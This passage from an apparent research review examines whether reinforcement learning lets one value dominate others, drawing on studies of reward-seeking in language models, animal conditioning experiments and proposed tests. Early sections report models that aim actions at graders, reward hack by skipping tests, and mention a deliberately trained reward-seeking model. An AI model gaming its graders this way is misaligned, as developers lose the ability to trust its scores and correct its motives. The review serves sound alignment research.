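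On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Although these rates were nearly the same, the late checkpoint was far more sensitive to beliefs about the grader in the promise test. The early checkpoint may have thought about graders nearly as often but given them less weight.

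Some of a model's processing about graders never appears in its output. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, a later model, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation had been helping it score well.

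### No such effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate Højmark and colleagues' o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model. Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement on automatically checked answers, a method known as RLVR. During a course in December, vigji applied Højmark and colleagues' method to these checkpoints and did not find the increase seen in o3.

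Olmo may have had too little reinforcement, or too little variety in it. *Physics of RL* predicts a threshold below which local methods catch up before reward-seeking has grown noticeably. Training that fell somewhat short of the threshold would therefore produce almost no increase in reward-seeking, rather than a proportionally smaller one. Olmo may also have started with a weaker tendency to think about graders, in which case it would have needed more environments.

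Or the method may not work as well on Olmo. A model can learn a document's contents but fail to use them while writing code. This happened in some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, where models seldom recalled what they had learned. Højmark and colleagues also retrained all the parameters of the o3 checkpoints on the documents, whereas the replication used adapters, small sets of added parameters that leave the original network unchanged. But adapters were enough to reveal grader-following in gpt-oss-120b, so this difference alone is unlikely to explain the result.

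One way to test the method would be to train a version of Olmo to please its grader and see whether the measurement detects the change. If it did, the null result would be good evidence that reinforcement can raise a model's abilities without making it more of a reward-seeker. For now, the null result counts against treating the o3 result as a general rule, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result for o3 itself.

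### Reward hacking beyond the tasks that taught it

Reward hacking is narrower than reward-seeking. A model reward hacks when it cheats the scoring, for example by skipping a difficult test so that its code appears to pass. It could learn this as a fixed trick, without any general tendency to seek reward from graders. Højmark and colleagues looked for this tendency in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack.

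They gave the models documents about graders' preferred coding style, which is unrelated to cheating. Training in reward hacking had increased the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Learning to cheat had thus made both models more attentive to what graders want, gpt-oss-120b much more so. Each comparison set the grader against another authority, so the grader's gain was the other authority's loss on those tasks.

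Reward hacking does not always carry over into other contexts. Mallen mentions a model studied by Anthropic that hacks its rewards in coding but behaves well in conversation. Here reinforcement seems to have added a bad disposition in one context and displaced nothing in the other. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that the company later set out to build a much worse model, to find out how bad a reward-seeking model could get without human intervention. A model built for this purpose can show what reward-seeking looks like once it has spread widely, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

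Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that a reinforced behaviour may not spread to other contexts because models behave differently depending on who they believe is judging them. When an automated program scores the work, they tend to follow its rules to the letter, with little regard for the task's purpose. They seem to do this less when a person is the judge. This separation is only as reliable as the model's ability to tell the two situations apart.

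Puria worries that a well-meant change could remove this boundary. Developers might delete general information about automated graders from a model's training text, hoping to make the model less motivated by them. But following rules to the letter would still earn reward. If the model could no longer connect this habit with automated graders, training might attach it to something broader, and the habit would then appear in work that people judge. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome.

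The same uncertainty affects inoculation prompting, in which developers change a model's instructions during training to permit the cheating that earns reward. They intend the model to cheat because it is following instructions, so that reinforcement strengthens obedience instead of reward-seeking. Puria points out that training might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and tie it to features of the environments where the developers used those instructions. The model would then look well behaved wherever those features were absent. Pope's argument about noisy credit assignment applies here, because developers can choose which behaviour to reward but have much less control over which motive the reward strengthens.

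### The spread of beneficial traits

Good dispositions may spread in the same way. In June 2026, OpenAI reported using reinforcement to train models to show traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in realistic situations from health, science, education and other domains. It then tested the models on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. They did better on over 80 per cent of them than a model that had received the same amount of computation without this training.

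If the effect is what it appears to be, developers would not need to reward honesty separately in every context. However, the training was varied, which should favour general dispositions most. A concern for honesty learned only from medical questions might not spread as far.

We also can't tell from better scores whether the new traits displaced anything. A truthful disposition might have replaced a tendency to flatter, or it might only outweigh that tendency in the situations the benchmarks cover. The models may even have learned what graders of such tests like. Højmark and colleagues recorded a model that sided with users over a grader because it thought graders would reward this choice. Changing the models' beliefs about their graders could help separate these explanations.

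A large experiment on 24 traits shows how hard it is to foresee such side effects. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, describes how a research group trained models to show more or less of each trait and measured what happened to all 24, giving 1,152 combinations (2 × 24 × 24). The group trained on examples rather than with reinforcement, so the pattern might differ under a policy gradient.

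Before publishing the results, the group invited others to predict them. It scored each entry by a rank correlation, which is 1 for an entry that orders the effects perfectly and about 0 for an uninformative one. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect theory could have scored only about 0.85. The winning entry, Quine, scored 0.36, or 0.28 if its many blank cells count as predictions of no effect. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30 with blanks counted that way, and the weakest entries scored 0.19. All the entries beat chance, so the traits affect one another in partly regular ways, but no one could yet predict with much confidence which trait would rise or fall when a developer trained another.

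## What animals and people show

Pope and Turner first presented shard theory as an account of human values, and the case for lasting shards still rests heavily on evidence from people. Nobody can rerun a person's childhood with different rewards, but psychologists have spent decades controlling the rewards of pigeons and rats and measuring how the animals divide their behaviour when more than one option is rewarded.

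### The matching law

In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), Herrnstein let three hungry pigeons peck at two keys, one red and one white. Each key delivered grain on a variable-interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after an irregular wait and stays available until the bird next pecks that key. Pecks during the wait produce nothing. Herrnstein varied the average wait on each key but kept the total available from both keys at 40 rewards an hour.

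The pigeons divided their pecks in nearly the same proportions as their rewards. If B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ the numbers of rewards from them, then

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂).

Psychologists call this the matching law. Suppose one key delivers a reward every 1.8 minutes on average and the other every 9 minutes. The keys then provide about 33 and 7 rewards an hour, or 83 and 17 per cent of the total. A bird that pecks 3,000 times in an hour should peck the better key about 2,500 times and the poorer one about 500. Herrnstein's birds never deviated from the prediction by more than about 8 percentage points. One of them spent 40 sessions on this pair of schedules, with 60 rewards per session, and was still pecking both keys at the end.

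A response that had almost disappeared could also recover. For 37 sessions, two of the birds got nothing from the white key and pecked almost entirely at the red one. Herrnstein then made white the better key, and within 20 sessions both birds were matching again.

The poorer key keeps its share of pecks because the longer it is left alone, the more likely a reward is to be waiting there. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* notes that an animal on such schedules therefore does well to try even a much poorer option occasionally. If rewards become available at random every 9 minutes on average, the chance that one is waiting is about 11 per cent after a minute away and 63 per cent after 9 minutes. On the better key, a peck one second after the last reward has less than a 1 per cent chance of being rewarded. According to *The active time model of concurrent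 choice*, matching earns the most reward possible on paired schedules of this kind, and a generalised form of the matching law also fits the foraging of wild pied wagtails.

Researchers have reported matching in mice, rats, monkeys and people too. However, most studies find that animals choose the better option somewhat less than the law predicts, as *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* notes. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives the general equation that psychologists use to allow for this:

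log(B₁ / B₂) = a · log(R₁ / R₂) + log b.

Here b measures bias towards one option for reasons other than how often it yields a reward, and a measures sensitivity to the rewards. In animals, a is typically about 0.8. If there is no bias and one option yields rewards five times as often as the other, the poorer option gets 22 per cent of responses, instead of the 17 per cent it would get if a were 1.

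Herrnstein at first thought that the birds treated the keys independently, pecking each at a rate proportional to its own rewards. This would be a strong form of coexistence, in which strengthening one habit doesn't weaken another. But the experiment couldn't test the idea, because the total was fixed, so one key's rewards always fell when the other's rose. In earlier work that Herrnstein cites, changing the rewards for one option also changed how often animals chose the other. Herrnstein later adopted a formula in which a response becomes less frequent as rewards from other sources increase.

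### Rewards paid per response

On a ratio schedule, each response has a certain chance of being rewarded, no matter how long ago the animal last tried it. Herrnstein and Donald Loveland tested pigeons with two such schedules in 1975. When one key had a higher chance of reward than the other, the birds came to peck that key almost exclusively.

The matching law can hold here too, but only at the extremes. Let x be the share of pecks on key 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that a peck on each key pays. Key 1 then provides a share of the rewards equal to

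x·q₁ / (x·q₁ + (1 − x)·q₂).

If q₁ and q₂ differ, this equals x only when x is 0 or 1. Suppose key 1 gives a reward once in 20 pecks and key 2 once in 100. A bird that divides its pecks equally gets 83 per cent of its rewards from key 1. If it then puts 83 per cent of its pecks there, key 1 provides 96 per cent of the rewards, and another such adjustment raises this to 99 per cent. On an interval schedule this feedback is much weaker, because extra pecks on the better key produce few extra rewards.

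The same kind of animal, working for the same grain, can therefore keep two habits or almost abandon one, depending on how the rewards become available. Many human rewards come on something like an interval schedule. A friend has more news after a month apart, and fruit ripens whether or not anyone checks the tree. Training a language model on automatically checked answers is closer to a ratio schedule, because a correct program earns the same reward however recently the model last wrote one. This may partly explain why one format displaced the others in Zhao and colleagues' models.

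However, the pigeons pecked both keys to get grain. The two kinds of pecking are closer to two strategies than to two values, so the experiments don't show whether wanting one thing can crowd out wanting another.

### Habits that return

Earlier experiments on language models could rarely distinguish an erased strategy from a dormant one. Psychologists have studied the same problem through extinction, in which an animal stops making a response that no longer earns rewards.

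The psychologist Mark Bouton showed that extinction depends heavily on context. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food in one chamber. In a second chamber, with a different smell and floor, pressing produces no food, and the rat gradually stops. Back in the first chamber, it starts pressing again, although the lever still provides no food. This effect, which Bouton called renewal, can also occur in a third chamber the rat has never seen, so the original habit seems to carry over to new places more readily than its extinction does.

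Bouton concluded that extinction mostly teaches the animal something new, such as "pressing doesn't work here", and leaves much of the original learning intact. An observer who watched the rat only in the second chamber would think the habit was gone. This is good evidence that a shard can survive a period without reinforcement, especially if the learner spends that period somewhere else.

A habit can also return after a long wait. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained rats for 10 days to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine, which arrived with a light and a tone. For the next 14 days, poking produced only the light and tone. After four more weeks in their home cages, the rats still poked for the drug when tested with the same cues.

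These experiments test whether the old response survives over days or weeks, and the renewed response usually fades again if it keeps going unrewarded. The rat's brain can also store the new learning alongside the old, but a network's later training may overwrite the parameters that a dormant strategy needs, so renewal in rats doesn't guarantee renewal in a network.

### Drugs against other rewards

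If the most reinforced want tended to displace the rest, drugs should show this most clearly. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day the rats tried each lever twice, then chose between them eight times, getting only the reward they chose.

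Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred saccharin to cocaine. The researchers raised the dose of cocaine sixfold, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and increased the lever presses required for each reward from two to eight. None of these changes reversed the preference. The rats did want cocaine, since those with no sweet alternative learned to prefer the cocaine lever to one that gave nothing.

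A long history with cocaine made little difference to whether rats preferred it to saccharin. Eleven rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. After ten days of choosing between the two, none preferred cocaine. Another 24 rats had already formed a stable preference for the cocaine lever when saccharin became available, and all but two lost that preference. Heavy reinforcement of one want evidently did not prevent another from guiding the rats' choices.

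The daily samples probably helped, because they ensured that every rat learned what saccharin was like. A rat free to press only the cocaine lever might have taken much longer to find out. In the mathematics of reinforcement, recovery also requires the learner to keep trying the rival option. People with an addiction have nobody to make them sample the alternatives every day.

The weaker want did not disappear either, as Lenoir and colleagues' rats still chose cocaine about 16 per cent of the time. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes a way to measure how much stronger one want is than the other. Researchers kept the requirement for cocaine at two lever presses and gradually raised the requirement for sweet water, up to 16 times as high, until the rats' preference reversed. The requirement at which a rat chooses both equally often puts two very different rewards on a common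 scale.

Marco Venniro and colleagues, working in Yavin Shaham's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), offered rats social contact, instead of a sweet reward, as the alternative to a drug. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that the rats chose time with another rat over either drug. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that the result held for both sexes, at different doses, and even for rats with high scores on a measure of addiction. In later work on cocaine, summarised in *What does a dollar mean to you*, every rat chose company every time unless it came after a long delay or with a punishment.

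Alcohol gave the opposite result. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022) found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to a cagemate's company. The rats had no clear preference in the first session, choosing alcohol 55 per cent of the time, but by the sixth session they chose it 80 per cent of the time. In another group, rats that lived alone became indifferent only when alcohol required 28 presses and company required 2. Rats that lived together still favoured alcohol when it required 32 presses, although they completed fewer trials.

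The rats preferred alcohol to company, but in the team's earlier work only about 15 per cent of rats of the same strain had preferred alcohol to saccharin. Whether rats chose alcohol therefore depended on what else was available. Differences in strain and procedure may also explain some of the contrast with Venniro's results.

Augier and colleagues' isolated rats also show why choices are a poor measure of how many wants an animal has. When only company was on offer, isolated rats pressed for it more than twice as often as rats that lived together, about 31 times a session compared with 14. When they had to choose between company and alcohol, both groups took alcohol in about 96 per cent of trials. The choice test alone would not have revealed that isolation had strengthened the want for company.

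Augier and colleagues note that addiction leads people to choose drugs more and more often over healthy rewards such as company. One value can therefore come close to dominating a human mind. The rat experiments suggest that this depends on the alternatives as well as on how much the drug has reinforced the habit, but most of them lasted weeks and offered one alternative at a time. Over several years of drug use, a person may lose rewards that could have competed with the drug, such as a job and friends.

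### How the brain selects an action

Animals need a way to choose among actions they can't perform together. Vertebrates do much of this choosing with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Even the lamprey, a jawless fish, has them.

Different regions of the lamprey's forebrain promote different actions, such as fleeing, tracking prey or attaching to a rock. Each sends signals to the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, and the signals for fleeing become stronger when a predator is near. The output neurons of the basal ganglia continuously inhibit the centres that control movement. When the signals for one action are strong enough, the striatum inhibits the output neurons that were blocking it, and the action goes ahead while the others remain inhibited.

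Reward changes these contests through dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. When an action turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the recently active connections into the striatum. The same situation then triggers the same action more easily. Pope and Turner describe shards in a similar way, as bidding for control and gaining strength from past rewards.

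The system selects one action at a time without removing the others. A lamprey that flees from a predator can still attach to a rock an hour later.

Zheng and colleagues tracked 380 dopamine neurons in male rats to see whether different neurons responded to cocaine seeking and to contact with another rat. The neurons were in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain important for reward. Twenty-two per cent responded during cocaine seeking but not to the contact, 17 per cent responded only to the contact, and 9 per cent responded to both.

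This overlap is small, but it is close to the 8 per cent of neurons expected to respond to both by chance if the two responses were unrelated. Repeated tests provide stronger evidence for distinct groups. When the rats sought cocaine a second time, 62 per cent of the neurons that had responded the first time did so again, and the figure for social contact was 56 per cent.

The two groups of neurons also inhibited each other. Half an hour with two young rats reduced the animals' later cocaine-seeking, but the same time with toy or anaesthetised rats did not. Activating a pathway into the ventral tegmental area that mainly reaches the social group had a similar effect. This looks like two shards in competition, and both remained. But other researchers have found considerable overlap between the neurons in this area that respond to food and those that respond to company, so not every want has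 its own set of neurons.

### Where people are a poor guide to networks

Animals' needs rise and fall, so a rat that works for food when hungry does something else when full. How this affects competing shards depends on how need and past reinforcement combine. Suppose a food shard's activation is its learned strength multiplied by the animal's hunger, which is 1 before a meal and 0 after it. Suppose also that a shard for company always has an activation of 1. The table shows the food shard's share of control under the softmax rule.

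| Learned strength of the food shard | Share when hungry | Share when full |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 6 | 99% | 27% |

Doubling the food shard's strength gives it almost complete control before meals but has no effect after them. If reinforcement instead added 3 to the shard's activation regardless of hunger, its share after a meal would rise from 27 to 88 per cent. Satiation therefore protects other values only if it can switch off a want no matter how strongly rewards have reinforced it. Drugs may be so disruptive because they bypass satiation. *shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 review by a recent graduate in cognitive science, contrasts them with juice, which tastes worse by the third glass.

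Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, but a language model's reward usually doesn't decline in this way, since the thousandth correct answer can earn as much as the first. The variety of human values is therefore weaker evidence about such models than about learners whose needs fluctuate.

The review's main criticism is that shard theory describes only part of human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, which Bouton and Herrnstein studied. But people can also direct their attention deliberately, follow explicit plans, and connect experiences from very different situations. A woman on a diet might reach for juice out of habit, then remember her plan and take water instead. Such top-down control can let her apply a value outside the context where she learned it, which makes it harder for shards to stay separate.

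The review nevertheless questions whether the planning shards must win. If a conscious plan to be healthy always overcame a craving, nobody would struggle with a diet. In people, deliberate plans and conditioned wants often stay in balance for years, and sometimes the wants win. This is evidence against agentic shards quickly taking over, at least in minds that cannot rewrite their own cravings.

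People also acquire many of their long-term aims by imitating others or listening to them. A child may decide to become a doctor without ever having been rewarded for treating anyone. That such aims persist is therefore not direct evidence about reinforcement. Language models are somewhat similar, since much of their initial variety may come from human writing.

One commenter on the review, who had spent 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience, thought that shard theory was right about networks trained by reinforcement but wrong about people. The commenter argued that people choose explicit goals through a separate process, and that shards cannot hide their predictions from one another because complex predictions pass through consciousness. The review's author mostly agreed, but suggested that denial and doublethink might be cases of competing shards. The author also wondered whether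 larger networks would develop higher-level goals without anyone adding a system for them. If they did, evidence from people would become more useful for understanding networks, and evidence from simple conditioning would become less useful.

Twin studies find that differences in people's political, moral and religious values are partly heritable, and that growing up in the same family often explains little of the variation. Some of the variety in human values may therefore come from inherited differences in how people respond to experience. Defenders of shard theory reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome probably doesn't specify circuits for mathematics. Genes could affect values indirectly, by changing what a person finds rewarding or learns easily.

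Another commenter, defending shard theory, similarly argued that a dog's brain in a human body would still develop different values from a person's, because it would find different foods rewarding and might never learn to read. On this account, a brain's design matters mainly through the rewards it generates and the abilities it allows. Even if that is right, there is little reason to expect people and language models to have the same values, or the same balance among them, because their rewards differ greatly.

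## Experiments that could decide between the views

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one of the three views. For example, a value that determines 90 per cent of an agent's decisions may be dominant, or the contexts that activate it may make up 90 per cent of the training. An experiment can decide between the views only if researchers agree beforehand which results would count against each.

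### What each view predicts

The table applies to a learner with two values, one of which earns reward much more often than the other. Here, a value is a measurable tendency, such as heading for red crosses, that stands in for a shard.

| | Coexistence | Dominance | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions over training | Each value keeps its own contexts, so overall shares settle near the frequency of those contexts | The common value gains share in the rare value's contexts and doesn't lose it again | The agent trades the two values off at the same rate in every context |
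| Map of contexts | Two regions with a stable border | One region spreads over the other | One region, which also covers cases that neither value covered before |
| Effect of removing the strongest value | Behaviour changes only in that value's contexts | Behaviour changes almost everywhere | Both old behaviours weaken together |
| Return of a neglected value | Immediate, or much faster than learning a new value | About as slow as learning a new value | Rewarding either old value revives both |

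The dominance column describes full dominance. If one value made nearly all the decisions while its rivals remained dormant, the result would match that column in the first two rows but not the last. For this kind of reason, *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends evaluating shard theory's claims separately.

Researchers should also fix the length of training in advance. In the earlier two-context example, the rarer shard weakened at first and recovered only later. Training for ten times as long as the agent takes to master the common context would allow time for such a recovery. Researchers would also check whether the agent still gives something up for the weaker value in its old contexts, to distinguish a merger from a takeover.

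### The closest test so far

Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young came closest to such a test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object, such as a blue diamond. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal for another 3 million steps, which produced 96 more agents. They tested every agent in 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

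An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the two-stage agents, training left them valuing features of the first goal much more than if those features had never appeared. But when the two goals shared a feature, the old value interfered with the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more strongly, and it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

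Brown and Young explain both results with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both until the goal's value reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the agent learns every feature equally fast. After training on red diamonds, red and diamond are each worth 0.5. A red cross is then worth 0.5, so training on red crosses splits the remaining 0.5 equally between red and cross, leaving red at 0.75 and cross at 0.25. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, red and cross would both have reached 0.5, and blue and diamond would have stayed at 0.5.

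A fuller version of this model, which allows for some features being easier to learn, correctly predicted the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear-cut cases. A version that used only the last goal was right in 77 per cent, so the earlier training mattered. Its order mattered less, since a version that left out the order was right in 87 per cent.

These results favour coexistence for goals with nothing in common, and show how an established value can deprive a new one of reinforcement when the goals overlap. However, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the old value never reduced the agent's reward. Each agent also had only one training run. A single score per object predicted about 90 per cent of the agents' preferences, which looks more like values that add together than shards that activate in different contexts.

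### Finding shards in parameter changes

Brown and Young inferred values from behaviour, but anyone who wants to remove a value must first find it in the network. Jacob Drori suggested a way to do this in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025). Drori starts from Pope and Turner's definition and treats a shard's computations as directions in parameter space, meaning patterns of increases and decreases across the network's parameters. Drori replaces the definition's reinforcement events with the parameter updates that reinforcement learning makes, and counts two updates as similar if they fall in the same cluster.

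Since one update might belong to several clusters, Drori proposes finding them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each input from a few reusable parts. It would approximate an update Δ as

Δ ≈ a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + … + aₙ·dₙ,

where the directions d₁ to dₙ are the same for every update and most of the amounts a₁ to aₙ are zero for any particular one. Each direction is a shard. The updates in which its amount is above zero are the events that shaped it.

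This experiment is difficult because the updates and the autoencoder are so large. Brown and Young's agents have 4.8 million parameters, so one update takes up about 19 megabytes and 10,000 updates about 190 gigabytes. For a language model with a billion parameters, 10,000 updates would take up 40 terabytes. The autoencoder needs two numbers per direction for each parameter in the network, so with 1,000 directions it would have 2 trillion parameters for the language model. Drori suggests studying only part of the network, or training the autoencoder during the reinforcement run so that it needs only the most recent updates. A method called L3D could store the directions in compressed form.

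It may also be impossible to reconstruct each update from only a few directions. Drori is hopeful because Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement changes language models very sparsely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 13 models and 10 training algorithms, the leading component of the parameter change grew almost linearly, so its later course could be forecast from early training. This component could be one growing shard or many growing together. To distinguish these possibilities, an autoencoder would need updates that reinforce different values at different times.

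Drori calls the definitions somewhat arbitrary and leaves the experiment for someone else to try. Even if the experiment works, it won't settle how many shards a network has, because the experimenter chooses the number of directions. A direction by itself also doesn't show which decisions a shard controls. To find out, researchers could add up everything training contributed along one direction, subtract it from the finished network, and check where behaviour changes.

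A tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company, could provide a cross-check. It splits a trained language model's parameters into small components, only a few of which the model needs for any one input. If the directions in the updates matched these components, Drori's shards would more likely be working parts of the network.

### Two values in two contexts

A direct test would put two values in competition and vary how often each earns reward. Every maze would contain a red cross and a blue ring, and reaching either would end the episode. On a white floor only the cross would earn a reward, and on a black floor only the ring. Researchers would first train agents equally on both floors until the agents chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, so that both values existed before the competition began. The researchers would then split the agents into groups that saw white floors in 50, 75,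 90 or 99 per cent of episodes. Further groups would train from the start on two shades of grey, to make the contexts more alike.

The experiment measures how often an agent reaches the ring on the black (or darker grey) floor in 1,000 new mazes at each checkpoint, with learning switched off. Using 1,000 mazes gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Each group should have about 20 agents with different random seeds.

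Ring-seeking could decline at 99:1 from lack of practice. The control agents would therefore see the same number of black-floored mazes, but their white-floored mazes would be replaced with mazes containing only a green plus. If ring-seeking persisted in these agents but not in the others, reinforcement of cross-seeking would have caused the decline.

The agents must also be able to tell the floors apart well enough for ring-seeking to pay. Suppose an agent identifies either floor correctly with probability a, and white floors make up a share f of episodes. When the floor looks black, the ring is the better choice only if

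(1 − f)·a > f·(1 − a),

which simplifies to a > f. At 99:1, an agent that misreads the floor 2 per cent of the time earns more by always going to the cross. Its ring-seeking should disappear even if nothing in the network favours dominance. Researchers would need to measure a separately, for instance by training part of the network to name the floor, and draw conclusions only from groups where it is well above f.

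In those groups, a lasting drop in ring-seeking on black floors to well below the control's level would be evidence against coexistence, while dominance would be less plausible if ring-seeking held steady even at 99:1. To test for merger, researchers would remove cross-seeking and test the agents on black floors. If ring-seeking were unaffected, the two values had not merged. If it also collapsed, the agent may have learned a single rule of reaching whichever object the floor calls for.

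Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that two reasoning methods persist under a 90:10 mix of problems, but they did not vary how alike the problems were. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows why checkpoints matter. Its agent trained in mazes where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then went reliably to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Someone who ended the experiment in the middle phase would have concluded that corner-seeking had become dominant. Researchers could also simulate the experiment with little compute, using the public code from *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, and write down the expected curves before training any network.

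### Withdrawing the reward

To find out whether a losing value is dormant or gone, researchers could take agents that had learned both values equally well and stop rewarding ring-seeking. Some agents would see only white floors, for 1, 10 or 100 times as many episodes as they had needed to learn ring-seeking. Others would still see black floors but get no reward for the ring there. Researchers would then reward ring-seeking again as before.

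The measure is the number of rewarded episodes an agent needs before it reaches the ring 90 per cent of the time. Long training can make a network slower to learn anything at all, so the control is a new object. Researchers would teach a copy of the same agent to seek a green diamond on a floor it had never seen, then calculate

saving = 1 − (episodes for the ring) / (episodes for the diamond).

If the ring takes 2,000 episodes and the diamond 20,000, the saving is 90 per cent. A saving near zero means the agent has kept almost none of the old value.

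An internal measurement would also help. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of language models, each trained on the outputs of the one before. Between the first generation and the tenth, the share of answers that visibly expressed the trait fell from 56 to 21 per cent, a drop of about 0.34. The reading from an internal probe for the trait fell by only 0.11 to 0.18 of the original model's reading, depending on the layer. The trait therefore faded faster from behaviour than from internal activity. But a probe for ring-seeking might only detect that the network still recognises rings, so relearning speed is the better evidence.

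A saving near zero after a short period of neglect would count against coexistence. If agents returned to the ring after a period of neglect a hundred times as long, before earning any new reward, that would count against dominance. Testing for merger needs an extra group, in which researchers stop rewarding both old values until both fade, then reward only ring-seeking. If cross-seeking did not recover at all on white floors, the values were still separate.

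### Letting the agent choose its contexts

The candy-shop argument requires an agent that controls which situations it enters. Researchers could add a corridor with two doors. The white door leads to a white-floored maze, where the cross earns 1, and the black door leads to a black-floored maze, where the ring earns 1.2. At first, they would train cross-seeking from the corridor onwards, with only the white door open, and train ring-seeking by placing the agent directly in black-floored mazes. Cross-seeking would then be trained in the corridor, as the health shard is in planning the walk home, while ring-seeking, like the candy shard, would be trained only where its reward is. The researchers would then open both doors.

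Researchers would record how often the agent takes the black door. In separate tests with learning turned off, they would place it in a black-floored maze and record how often it reaches the ring. Starvation requires both rates to fall. If only the first fell, the agent would still seek the ring as strongly as ever in black-floored mazes but would have fewer chances to do so.

This design needs two controls. One group of agents would go through a random door each time, which would show what happens without choice. Each agent in another group would get the same sequence of mazes as one of the free agents, but without choosing it. If ring-seeking faded equally fast in the free agent and the agent matched to it, the cause would be lack of practice, and choice would matter only by reducing that practice.

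A preference for the white door could also be an ordinary early lead that takes time to wear off. The two-option formula gives a rough idea of how long. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that takes the black door 5 per cent of the time would need about 620 updates to reach even odds, and one that takes it 1 per cent of the time would need about 2,700. Only a preference that lasts far longer than this would suggest that cross-seeking is keeping the agent away from the ring.

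If most agents moved to the black door on schedule, or kept ring-seeking intact behind it, the prediction that agentic shards seize power would fail in this setting. The coexistence prediction would fail if the free agents lost ring-seeking and the random-door agents kept it. To test for merger, researchers would let the agent see both mazes from the corridor and vary how far away each object was. An agent with a merged value should weigh both distances, so ignoring the ring's distance when choosing a door would be evidence against merger.

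### Planting a skill gap

*Physics of RL* proposes experiments on small language models in which reward-seeking competes with ordinary ways of doing a task. Researchers would first need tasks on which reasoning about the grader earns more reward than ordinary methods. For example, a grader might give full marks to any summary with a certain heading, and a model could work this out from the grading notes. Researchers could create this gap in reward by training the model to be better at one approach, or by revising the tasks until one appeared. The model might never discover reasoning about the grader in a small training run, so researchers would also train it to imitate examples of such reasoning until it appeared in, say, 5 per cent of attempts.

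Researchers would then run reinforcement on one task at a time. The toy model predicts a roughly S-shaped rise in reward-seeking, and a faster rise where the gap is larger. After each run, they would test the model on the other tasks to measure transfer. If training on summaries raised reward-seeking from 5 to 50 per cent on summaries and from 5 to 12 per cent on untrained programming tasks, the rises in log-odds would be 2.94 and 0.95, and the transfer would be the ratio of the second to the first, about 0.32. Researchers would calculate the same ratio for the ordinary skills, because the argument for reward-seeking requires it to transfer at least as well as they do.

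Finally, researchers would train models on groups of tasks of different sizes and find the smallest starting share of reward-seeking from which it takes over. The toy model predicts that this share is smaller for larger groups. The total number of attempts should stay constant, because otherwise the larger groups also get more training. As a second control, researchers would give the model a harmless habit that is equally general and earns a similar advantage, such as restating the question before answering. If both habits spread equally well, task variety favours general habits rather than reward-seeking in particular.

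To distinguish the three views, researchers could add a few tasks on which reasoning about the grader lowers the reward. Coexistence predicts that the model will keep using its ordinary methods on those tasks, while dominance predicts that reward-seeking will spread to them and persist. If the required starting share did not fall as the group grew, the argument that variety produces dominance would lose its main support. Merger predicts that suppressing the model's reasoning about graders would also damage its ordinary methods, so that view would fail if those methods still worked as well as before.

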